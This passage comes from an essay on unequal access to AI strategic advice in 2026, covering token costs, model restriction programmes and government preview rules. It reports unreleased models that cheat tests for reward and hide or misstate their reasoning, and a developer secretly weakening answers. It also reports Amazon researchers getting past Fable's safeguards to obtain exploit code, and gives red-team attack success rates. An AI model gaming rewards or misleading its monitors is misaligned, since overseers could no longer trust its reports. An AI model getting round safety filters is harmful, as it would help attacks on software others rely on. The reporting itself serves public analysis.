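| Ministry | $50,000 | 6,250 | 25,000 | Two and a half days |
| Large firm | $200,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 | 15 hours |

All four can afford a good analysis of an important decision, but only the ministry and the firm can routinely afford 1,000, and the firm could buy that many for every contract it signs.

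The table probably makes households look worse off than they are, because a flat subscription can be far cheaper than paying by the token. In June, *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reported that the heaviest use of a $200 ChatGPT plan would cost up to $14,000 at token prices. That would pay for 1,750 of the $8 analyses. If a subscriber could use that whole allowance on her own dispute, one month's subscription would buy the exercise that the table puts 17 years away. Developers can tighten these limits at any time, and Danjou expects them to keep doing so.

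People can also share the bill. In a union with 10,000 members, 1,000 runs on Fable 5.2 would cost each member 41 cents. Token prices are therefore a much bigger obstacle for someone acting alone than for people who have already organised.

### When nobody can check the answer

It isn't clear that the thousandth run is worth paying for. If a customer can recognise a correct answer, extra runs are extremely useful. Let p be the chance that one run finds the answer. The chance that at least one of n independent runs finds it is:

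1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 runs will succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of 1,000 almost always will. In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or software test can often pick out the run that worked. Ord expects inference compute to help most with such tasks.

The official wants to know whether to accept the severance offer or hold out. If the answer is to hold out in 600 of 1,000 runs, she still can't tell whether the majority is right. All the runs come from one model, so if it learned something wrong about how insurance companies bargain, the error could affect every run.

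Averaging shows how quickly the benefit runs out. Suppose each run estimates how much management would pay to avoid a strike. The estimates have a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average of n runs is then:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation ρ is 0.5, ten runs reduce the error by 26% and 1,000 runs reduce it by 29%. On Fable 5.2, ten runs cost about $45 and 1,000 cost about $4,100, so the firm would pay about 90 times as much to reduce the error by three more percentage points. The correlation is invented for this example, but no number of runs can remove an error that all of them share. Asking models from several developers might help more, since they are more likely to make different mistakes.

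A model could also choose the best of the 1,000 answers. This would cost less than the runs, but the model may not choose well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November test in which none of six recent models did Epoch's own work tasks to the standard it expects of its employees. A model that falls short of such a standard may also fail to recognise work that meets it. If the judge shares the writer's blind spots, generating more answers might only give it more chances to choose a wrong one.

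There is little direct evidence on how much extra compute improves strategic advice. The closest is Anthropic's published comparisons of Fable 5.2 with the cheaper Opus 5.5, but Anthropic sells both models, and the comparisons vary the model rather than the number of runs. On a test of office work called AA-Briefcase, Fable met 66.1% of the requirements on a checklist and Opus met 61.2%. But Opus had a slightly higher Elo rating on the same test, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, at 1,800 to Fable's 1,785. With a gap that small, each would win about half the time. For twice the price per token, Fable seems to have given more complete answers, but not ones that judges preferred.

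The Remote Labor Index suggests the opposite. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of projects and Opus 5.5 on 21.3%. People judge success there too, so extra spending can improve results on work that no program can mark. Ord's other rule of thumb is that inference compute helps with tasks that take people a long time. Freelance projects and campaign planning both do.

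Strategic questions also have parts that people can check. The official can look up whether management's deadline has any legal basis, and she can recognise a good counter-offer that she would never have thought of. Extra runs should help with both.

Extra runs may help management more. If its lawyers want a loophole in a draft agreement, each run can propose one, and a lawyer can confirm it by reading the clause. Management needs only one working loophole, while the union has to find and close them all. The value of extra compute may therefore depend less on whether a question is strategic than on which side is looking for something it can recognise once found.

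The bargaining experiment with a staff representative and a manager could test this cheaply. Both sides would use the same model, but one would get a single run per question and the other a hundred. If the side with a hundred runs gained only when it drafted the contract, large budgets would be much less worrying for ordinary disputes than for legislation and other detailed rules.

### Staff, data and the skill to use advice

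Tokens are a small part of the cost of a single decision. The official would need 25 hours to read all the documents herself at 250 words a minute. If her time is worth $50 an hour, the $8 analysis saves $1,250 of reading time. But she still has to check its main claims, persuade the committee and meet management. If this takes 25 hours, the tokens make up less than 1% of the cost of getting the advice and acting on it.

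Software companies have had a different experience. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said his team's computing cost far more than its employees, and Landymore describes one worker who used more than $150,000 of tokens in a month. Such spending is still unusual. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 23% of technology leaders spent $200–500 per developer per month, and 6% of organisations spent more than $2,000, according to Computer Weekly's *Gartner*. Even so, Uber reportedly used up its AI budget for 2026 in four months, according to Khaleej Times' *Cheaper AI is better* (2026).

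Programming agents are expensive because they work in loops for hours, using software tests to decide when to try again. An adviser that answers a few questions a month uses far less. One that watched continuously for signs of the drift would be more like a programming agent. Repeating the $8 analysis every hour would cost $5,760 a month on Fable 5.2 and $1,440 on GPT-6.1 Sol. But most hourly checks would find nothing new, so a cheap model could do them and call on an expensive one only when something changed.

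A reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that their trend covers only the price of thinking. Open-ended work also requires retries, checks and human approval, and the reader expects those costs to fall much more slowly. In the official's case, a 13-fold fall would cut the price of the analysis from $8 to about 60 cents in a year, but her 25 hours of work would still cost $1,250. As tokens get cheaper, more of a rich organisation's advantage would come from its staff.

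Watkins similarly argues that companies can't gain a lasting advantage from AI that everyone can buy cheaply. Private data can give them one, and so can skill, as the uneven results of the Kenyan trial suggest. The official can't buy the insurance company's payroll records or its database of past settlements, and she can't learn what they contain by running the AI another thousand times on her own documents.

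## Judging rules that limit a model to approved users

Money only helps with models that are on sale. In April 2026 the strongest model Anthropic had announced was Claude Mythos Preview, which was limited to approved partners. The official's union could not have bought an answer from it, even though the $8 analysis of her dispute would have cost only $25 at the rates Anthropic set for those partners.

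Developers mostly restrict models because someone could misuse them. The restrictions differ so much in their effects that it makes little sense to be for or against all of them. Five questions help to tell them apart:

- What does the developer withhold: a whole model, or only its answers on some topics?
- From whom does the developer withhold it?
- How long will the restriction last, and what would end it?
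- Who decides, and by what criteria?
- Can people appeal against a refusal, and to whom?

How much a restriction limits strategic advice depends mostly on what the developer withholds. If the developer sends only questions about viruses to a weaker model, the official loses nothing. If it keeps its best model to itself, she loses that model's help with everything, including the severance offer, even if the developer was only worried about viruses.

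### Mythos Preview and its approved partners

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but said it did not plan to release it publicly. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They would use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers could, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

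Anthropic withheld the whole of Mythos Preview from the public, though the danger was in hacking. Because it is a general-purpose model, the public also went without its help on contracts, negotiations and policy. The partners received it for security work, but it could also look for weaknesses in a rival's takeover bid, so whether they gained a strategic advantage depended on how strictly they kept to the stated purpose.

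Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), but declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). If the insurance company had been among them, the union might never have known. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing organisations on this basis is a sensible way to decide whose software to protect first, but it favours those that are large or that supply large ones.

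The public waited nine weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone on 9 June. When export controls took Fable offline soon afterwards, some Glasswing members kept access to Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Anthropic had never set a date for a public release, which it said depended on better safeguards. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built good enough safeguards. A week later it judged its own robust enough for release. Anthropic may have finished the work that week, but nobody outside the company could have planned around the date.

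Anthropic chose the partners itself, while holding talks with the US government. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that most organisations had no formal way to apply and that many spent two months lobbying the company for access. Those that failed to get in could keep lobbying but had no written decision to appeal against.

OpenAI's restrictions were narrower. On 30 April it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to verified defenders, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). It later gave vetted researchers a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards for finding bugs and studying malware. In September it announced a broad release of its Astra model but limited the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Ordinary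 customers can still get Astra's help with a negotiation, but they had to wait for it. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the whole release over possible cybersecurity risks.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic moved to a similar arrangement in June, when it launched Claude Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners on the same day as Fable 5. The two are the same underlying model, but separate AI systems called classifiers check every request to Fable. If a classifier detects a question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The same happens if a classifier flags possible distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

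Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to be cautious, so they also caught harmless requests. Most biology questions went to Opus. Even so, rerouting affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and in the rest Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos.

An average of 5% can hide large differences between users. If 4% of sessions belonged to biologists and security specialists whose work always triggered a classifier, everyone else would trigger one in only about 1% of their sessions, and would still get an answer from a strong model when they did. Fable 5 was four points ahead of Opus 4.8 on a general index of AI ability, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

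Fable's treatment of questions about building advanced AI was more troubling. At launch, Anthropic deliberately weakened Fable's answers to requests such as designing the infrastructure for training a large model. It did this by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model, without telling users. Developers and researchers were furious. Anthropic quickly changed the rule, and Fable now either refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model. Users are notified in both cases.

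Secretly weakened answers are worse than refusals for someone seeking advice. A person who is refused can ask elsewhere, and a person who is told that the developer has weakened an answer can treat it with more caution. Someone who isn't told can't appeal, and she is unlikely to notice the difference herself, given that some people in Project Deal preferred the weaker agent's results.

The Batch also objects that the revised rule hinders customers who want to build AI that competes with Anthropic's. It compares this to Microsoft telling developers they couldn't use Windows to write rival software. Anthropic gives up revenue for the sake of safety when it refuses to help with a virus or a cyberattack, but refusing to help build AI may also protect its revenue. Outsiders therefore have more reason to want someone independent to check what it refuses. People blocked by this rule may also have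 fewer options. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* listed programmes through which organisations can apply for fewer cybersecurity safeguards, but knew of no equivalent for AI research.

### Whether the filters reach strategic advice

Filters on hacking and biology should rarely affect strategic advice, and test results support this. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again the same model, and their scores differ only on tasks where Fable's safeguards step in. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research, while a single score covers both models on tests of office work and freelance projects. Their token prices are also the same. An electricity company with access to Mythos should therefore get no better advice on a pay dispute than a union that pays for Fable.

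The exceptions come from people whose work Fable blocked by mistake. The Forethought researcher who reported frequent blocks in June was sure that the cybersecurity and AI research safeguards weren't responsible, and thought the biology filter explained only some of the blocks. In the same discussion, someone described being blocked when asking about a Forethought article's point that the human brain is undertrained. That person suspected the AI research filter, and another commenter suggested the biology filter. Users who can't tell which rule caused a block will find it hard to rephrase their question or contest the decision.

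Filters on AI research could matter more for the drift than filters on hacking. A voter who wants to know how soon AI could replace most civil servants needs an adviser that can discuss how quickly AI research is speeding up. That is very different from asking how to train a model, but a cautious classifier might block both.

Any Fable subscriber could test this. If Fable answered all 300 of a varied set of questions about strategy and institutions, she could be 95% confident that the filters block fewer than about 1% of such questions. She would have to repeat the test after each release, because Anthropic keeps adjusting the filters. Fable 5.1, released in September, intervened 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and some users could expect roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*.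 The complaints from June may therefore be out of date.

### Applying for fewer safeguards

In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced Glasswing's invitations with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes who qualifies. It also reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten simulated cyberattacks, five times each, under different safeguards:

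| Level of access | Who can apply | Usual wait | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Nobody needs to | None | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense | Security teams, some small firms, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws | A few days | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | Organisations that test security by simulating attacks | A few weeks | 0 of 50 | 34 |

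With Red Team access, Opus succeeded 68% of the time, about the same as with no safeguards. The first level of approval therefore leaves most of the restriction on attacks in place. That restriction matters less to someone who only wants to analyse malware, since the test involved carrying out attacks. A third level, Specialized Access, has the fewest blocks and is for a few organisations that may test systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government review those applicants together, and existing Glasswing members move into this level automatically.

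The new system does much better on the five questions than Glasswing did. It publishes its criteria and rough waiting times, and small applicants have a chance of approval. Even under the older programme, the researcher behind AppSec Santa was blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon. People who think the filters have blocked legitimate work can fill in Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form. But Anthropic writes the criteria, judges the applications and handles the complaints. The programme also isn't open to people on the free plan, according to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

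### Models that stay inside the company

Filters and vetting apply to models that at least some outsiders can use. Staff also use models that their company never releases. In August, Anthropic's risk report described "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5. Staff used both models heavily, and the company had no plans to release Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Model 2 was a smaller advance than the first Mythos model. The public loses little from such a decision if a similar model comes out soon afterwards.

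By November the gap seemed larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described internal models at the two companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely, partly because developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. The most advanced models also sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it. Some staff thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

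The sources are anonymous, but some of what these models can do is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. But mathematicians can check a proof, and developers can train a model on problems with checkable answers. The proof is therefore weak evidence of how much better an internal model would be at planning a strike or a lobbying campaign.

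Internal-only use does badly on all five questions. It withholds everything, including strategic advice, from everyone outside the company. The company doesn't have to set a date or test for ending it, the company's executives decide, and outsiders can't apply for access. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety, which in this case would mean releasing too much. There is some evidence that executives listen to such concerns. OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised them, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

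If the employees are right about the models, however, the staff who use them have a smaller advantage than it seems. A model that misleads the people monitoring it might also mislead an executive who asks how to beat a competitor. The staff's lead in trustworthy advice could then be much smaller than their models' lead in ability, but it would grow suddenly if a company learned how to make such a model honest and still let only its own staff use it.

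One compromise, described in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, is to offer outsiders the model's abilities through products for business, science and mathematics. This could preserve much of the benefit for science, but for strategic advice it could be worse than no release at all. A business product might help the insurance company plan its negotiations, while the union official would have nothing comparable. If nobody outside the AI companies had the model, she and the insurer would at least be on equal terms.

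### Four decisions at Anthropic

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed several decisions to hold back. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents them as voluntary first steps towards rules that he wants governments to impose on every frontier developer. They are easy to confuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, whereas Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training. The pause on releases is a separate decision, and it affects the public very differently:

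| Decision | Who has to wait | Likely effect on the access gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pause general release of new frontier models until the misuse classifiers improve | The public | Widens it |
| Delay full internal deployment of one frontier model | Most staff | Narrows it for a while |
| Delay training of the next model by at least six weeks | Everyone, including staff | Gives the public time to catch up, if releases resume |
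| Wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | Staff who work on making models more capable | Slows its growth slightly |

The pause on releases matters most for strategic advice. Anthropic's stated reason is that its classifiers, which look for misuse in fields such as hacking and biology, weren't yet good enough for more capable models. Until the classifiers improve, the public also has to do without the new models' help on everything else.

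The 14-day wait does little about this. It covers research to make future models more capable, and safety work can start as soon as the company approves a model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. As these reports describe it, the rule wouldn't stop a manager from asking the new model how to respond to a competitor or a proposed law.

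The wait could matter more in the long run, because models that help to build better models could make a fixed lag very harmful. If the public gets a model 13 weeks after staff do, a 14-day wait still leaves the company 11 weeks to use it for capabilities research before anyone else can. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, and 90 days would take up almost all of the 13 weeks.

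### Misuse and time for defenders

The main argument for restricting models is that a few people could use them to do enormous harm. Someone with little skill might use an unfiltered Mythos model to attack a hospital, and patients would suffer whether or not they had ever used AI. The main reply is that the risk justifies blocking dangerous answers but not withholding the whole model.

Fable supports that reply, as long as the filters work. Before its launch, outsiders who were offered rewards for breaking the filters spent more than 1,000 hours trying and found no universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the filters on any request. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. By November, Anthropic had stopped releasing its next models because it thought its filters were too weak for them. A company that doesn't trust its filters may withhold a model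 entirely, so people who want strategic advice from the newest models benefit from better filters on hacking requests, even if they never make such requests.

Restriction also gives defenders time. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as high because the survey covered only some partners. But finding flaws is now easier than confirming, disclosing and fixing them, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that it had not yet reduced the risk enough. The head start is also limited. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

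When Apple or the Linux Foundation uses this time to fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. That weakens the objection that the time only helps defenders who have the model. But few defenders had direct access. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the best tools, and about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview in June, which is at most one in a thousand.

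If a bank uses a better model to fix its software, its customers benefit, but if it uses the model for strategic advice on negotiating with its staff, the staff may lose. Giving a few large organisations early access can therefore be good policy for security and bad policy for advice, and a general-purpose model provides both. The need to help defenders justifies early access only for security work, so someone has to check that partners use the model only for that.

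### Private gatekeepers and large firms

The first objection to restricting a model is that its developer decides who gets access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose which security companies get the best tools, which is why Axios called them kingmakers. The choice is partly political, because an American company may think first of the software that Americans depend on, while people in a smaller country might prefer their own government's security agency to get access. Anthropic's staff weigh these competing claims without having been elected, and the people who lose out can't vote to remove them.

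One reply is that someone had to decide quickly, and the developer knew most about what the model could do. That was a good reason in April, but it gets weaker as restrictions become routine. Anthropic seems to agree in principle. When it launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public organisations might eventually take over this kind of security work. Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* calls that line conclusive. For now, Anthropic still makes most of these decisions itself, with help from the US government on the most powerful systems.

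The other objection is that restricted access favours large firms. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the richest companies in the world, and they got some free use of a model that smaller competitors couldn't buy. Approval can also help a company win customers. The security firm Elisity advertises its place in Anthropic's verification programme and says it is the first vendor of its kind to announce one.

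Anthropic can answer that large firms run much of the software everyone uses, and that it has tried to help smaller organisations too. It gave $4 million to open-source security groups and now scans open-source projects for free with its strongest models. Small security firms and individual researchers can apply for Defense access. These measures answer much of the objection for security work. Approved firms also gain no advantage in strategic advice as long as Fable and Mythos are the same model and the public can buy Fable. But if approved firms had a general-purpose model that nobody else could buy, as they did for nine weeks in the spring, their advantage would spread from security to bargaining and lobbying.

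## Checking which governments get a model first and which countries are shut out

Until June 2026, American developers mostly decided for themselves who could use their strongest models. The US government then began to take part in those decisions, which could give its officials better models than their own citizens or foreign officials have. They can use the first advantage to outplan the people who are supposed to be able to vote them out, and the second to outplan other countries in negotiations over trade, debt or arms.

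A government can have better AI advice than other countries without having better advice than its own citizens. Suppose Washington let every American use a new model and barred everyone else. American voters would have the same model as their officials, but Kenya's trade ministry would go into talks with a weaker adviser than the American delegation had. If Washington kept the model for its own officials, American voters and Kenyan negotiators would both have weaker advice than those officials. An advantage over citizens matters more for the drift, because citizens have to be able to resist their own state. An advantage over other countries could still speed up the drift, since a government that fears a better-advised rival has a reason to hand more of its decisions to AI.

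### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a system of government previews. Asterisk described it as exclusive access for up to 30 days before public release. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the previews voluntary for developers and expressly authorises no compulsory licensing. It also places the 30 days before a developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", rather than before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners then have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

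The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, decides which models qualify based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Officials work with developers to choose the partners.

An earlier draft of the executive order had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and one early version would have made the review compulsory. The legal analysis in Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that the review may be close to compulsory in practice, because a developer that declines risks security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

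The rules on what officials may do with a model during the preview matter for strategic advice. An official testing whether it can hack into a power station has access to the whole model, so she could also ask it how to win a trade dispute or get a bill through Congress. The order provides for limits on how the government uses the models, but it leaves the details of those limits to a later framework.

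The preview also covers only models that a developer plans to release. Anthropic never meant to release its Model 2, so there is no release date to count back 30 days from. A developer's staff can therefore have access to a model that neither the state nor the public has.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers, including Americans who used Fable, the public version.

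According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers prompted the directive when they found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison because those models were publicly available. If the result is right, the directive took a general-purpose adviser away from what Anthropic says were hundreds of millions of people and added very little security.

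The government let some American organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic's partners outside the United States were still waiting for Mythos 5. Fable came back with an extra cybersecurity classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. The term is vague, but the classifier is the only change to Fable that Anthropic describes.

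Anthropic also promised the government more early access to future models that are much more capable in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to test them. The directive has ended, but these promises remain in effect.

A future directive might cut off only foreign users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. A developer with such controls could comply and keep serving Americans. The government would get far fewer complaints from its own voters and companies, so it might issue such directives more readily.

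### GPT-5.6 and the list of approved partners

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company's participation. OpenAI's own announcement says only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would have to approve each customer.

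All the partners were based in the United States, but their employees abroad could also use the model, according to The New Indian Express. If one partner was an American bank, its London staff could use GPT-5.6 while a British competitor could not. OpenAI didn't name the partners, so the British bank would not have learned from OpenAI that its competitor had access.

The restriction lasted 13 days. The Commerce Department approved a public launch after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. OpenAI began the general release on 9 July.

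A week later, CNBC reported that the government had taken over deciding who gets new frontier models. The report, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relies on two unnamed sources, and a White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, adds that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval. The reports and the denial may conflict less than they seem to, because a company can volunteer a list of names and still feel unable to go ahead until the government agrees.

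By October the government's formal role at Anthropic looked narrower, because it helped review applicants only for the highest level of the company's new security programme.

Outsiders still can't check how the wider system works. Officials finished the framework for previews on 1 August and showed it to a selected group of technology companies that mostly excluded smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it (Stan, 2026, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*). They argue that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies. A small developer that doesn't know what counts as a covered model can't plan a release around the rules, and it may design its safeguards for the wrong test.

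The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 3 December, officials met six companies that had signed a separate AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies' commitments, including hiring an external auditor by the end of the year and aiming for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January. None of the commitments concerns who gets a model first or what officials may use it for.

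### Testing a model and choosing its customers

US officials say they want early access to find threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before a model is in wide use, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Early access makes sense because developers earn money from releases, so they may judge their own safeguards too generously, and because security agencies may know about attackers that developers don't. The executive order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, which does more good if it starts before attackers have the model. Anthropic objected to the June directive but wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it does so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

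OpenAI complied with the restriction it faced but didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it objected that such a process keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners in other countries. It accepted a short delay because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, saw some sense in extensive safety testing but specifically disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", TechCentral reports.

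OpenAI earns more when it sells to everyone, but Altman's distinction is a good one. Testing requires experts, time and perhaps a version of the model without safeguards. Choosing 20 companies adds less to safety, and it gives those companies a general-purpose adviser that their competitors can't buy. It can be defended as a trial run, since some problems appear only in ordinary use and it is fairly safe to look for them with a small group of known customers. But a trial run doesn't require all the customers to be American or their names to be secret.

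Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its power over the list against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts and labelled it a supply chain risk, which stops defence contractors from using its technology. Some observers therefore saw the June directive as punishment. The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later counts against that explanation, or at least shows that the government would also restrict a company it got on with better.

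The NSA's role creates another conflict of interest. The agency decides which models the government sees early. Leicht points out that an intelligence agency would want to know which flaws a new model is about to reveal, because it could exploit them before anyone installs a fix.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues against relying on restricted access. It says a temporary restriction may have been right for the first Mythos model, but predicts that open-weight and foreign models will soon catch up. It favors spending money on fixing weak systems instead. The administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the main civilian cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. That proposal weakens the government's case for restricting access, because a delay protects hospitals and power stations only if someone uses the time to fix their software.

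### Allies, banks and poorer countries

When Anthropic announced its first Mythos partners in April, officials in allied capitals found only American corporations on the list, according to Leicht. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to organisations in more than 15 countries. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, interprets this partly as an attempt to make amends with Europe. Trump also signed his order on 2 June, and ten days later the directive barred all foreigners from the newer Mythos 5.

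Allied governments had little influence over what happened next. President Macron met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the sidelines of the G7 summit in Évian, and other leaders met Trump and the AI companies there. According to RUSI, they didn't discuss the directive, and the meeting settled nothing.

The company had an unusually close relationship with Britain. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so some British officials worked with the model before the American public had it. British users still lost access on 12 June along with everyone else.

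The European Union relies on law instead. Published articles of its AI Act let the EU's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. RUSI prefers this to a classified American threshold. For strategic advice, however, the right to inspect a model is much less useful than the right to use it. A European trade negotiator gains nothing from a colleague's safety evaluation if her own department can't use the model.

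Banks' access varied widely with their size and country. JPMorganChase was one of Anthropic's first partners. For small American banks, Trump's order tells agencies to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities obtain security tools, including the strongest models "where appropriate". A foreign bank that wanted a Mythos model had no such government help and depended on Anthropic choosing it.

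Poorer countries have even less bargaining power. Leicht explains that a large market used to be a good argument for access, because a software company could serve another million customers at almost no extra cost. But every AI answer uses scarce computing power, so a developer that is short of chips has to give up one customer to serve another. A country with many potential users but little money is therefore not a very attractive customer.

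Several countries and regions are trying to depend less on American companies. RUSI lists Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and UlizaLlama in Africa. Industry partners in Britain, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, plan a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Others build on Chinese models. Singapore's national programme uses Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. The US government can't switch these systems off with a letter, but many of them will give weaker advice.

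Countries that turn to Chinese models may face government controls too. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

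A ministry in Africa that has already downloaded a Chinese model can therefore keep using it, and its staff can use newer models through a website. But a Chinese company might need Beijing's permission to install an unpublished model in the ministry's own data centre, where the ministry's questions would stay private. That privacy matters a lot for strategic advice, because the questions reveal what a government plans to do.

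### Duvenaud's prediction and the record so far

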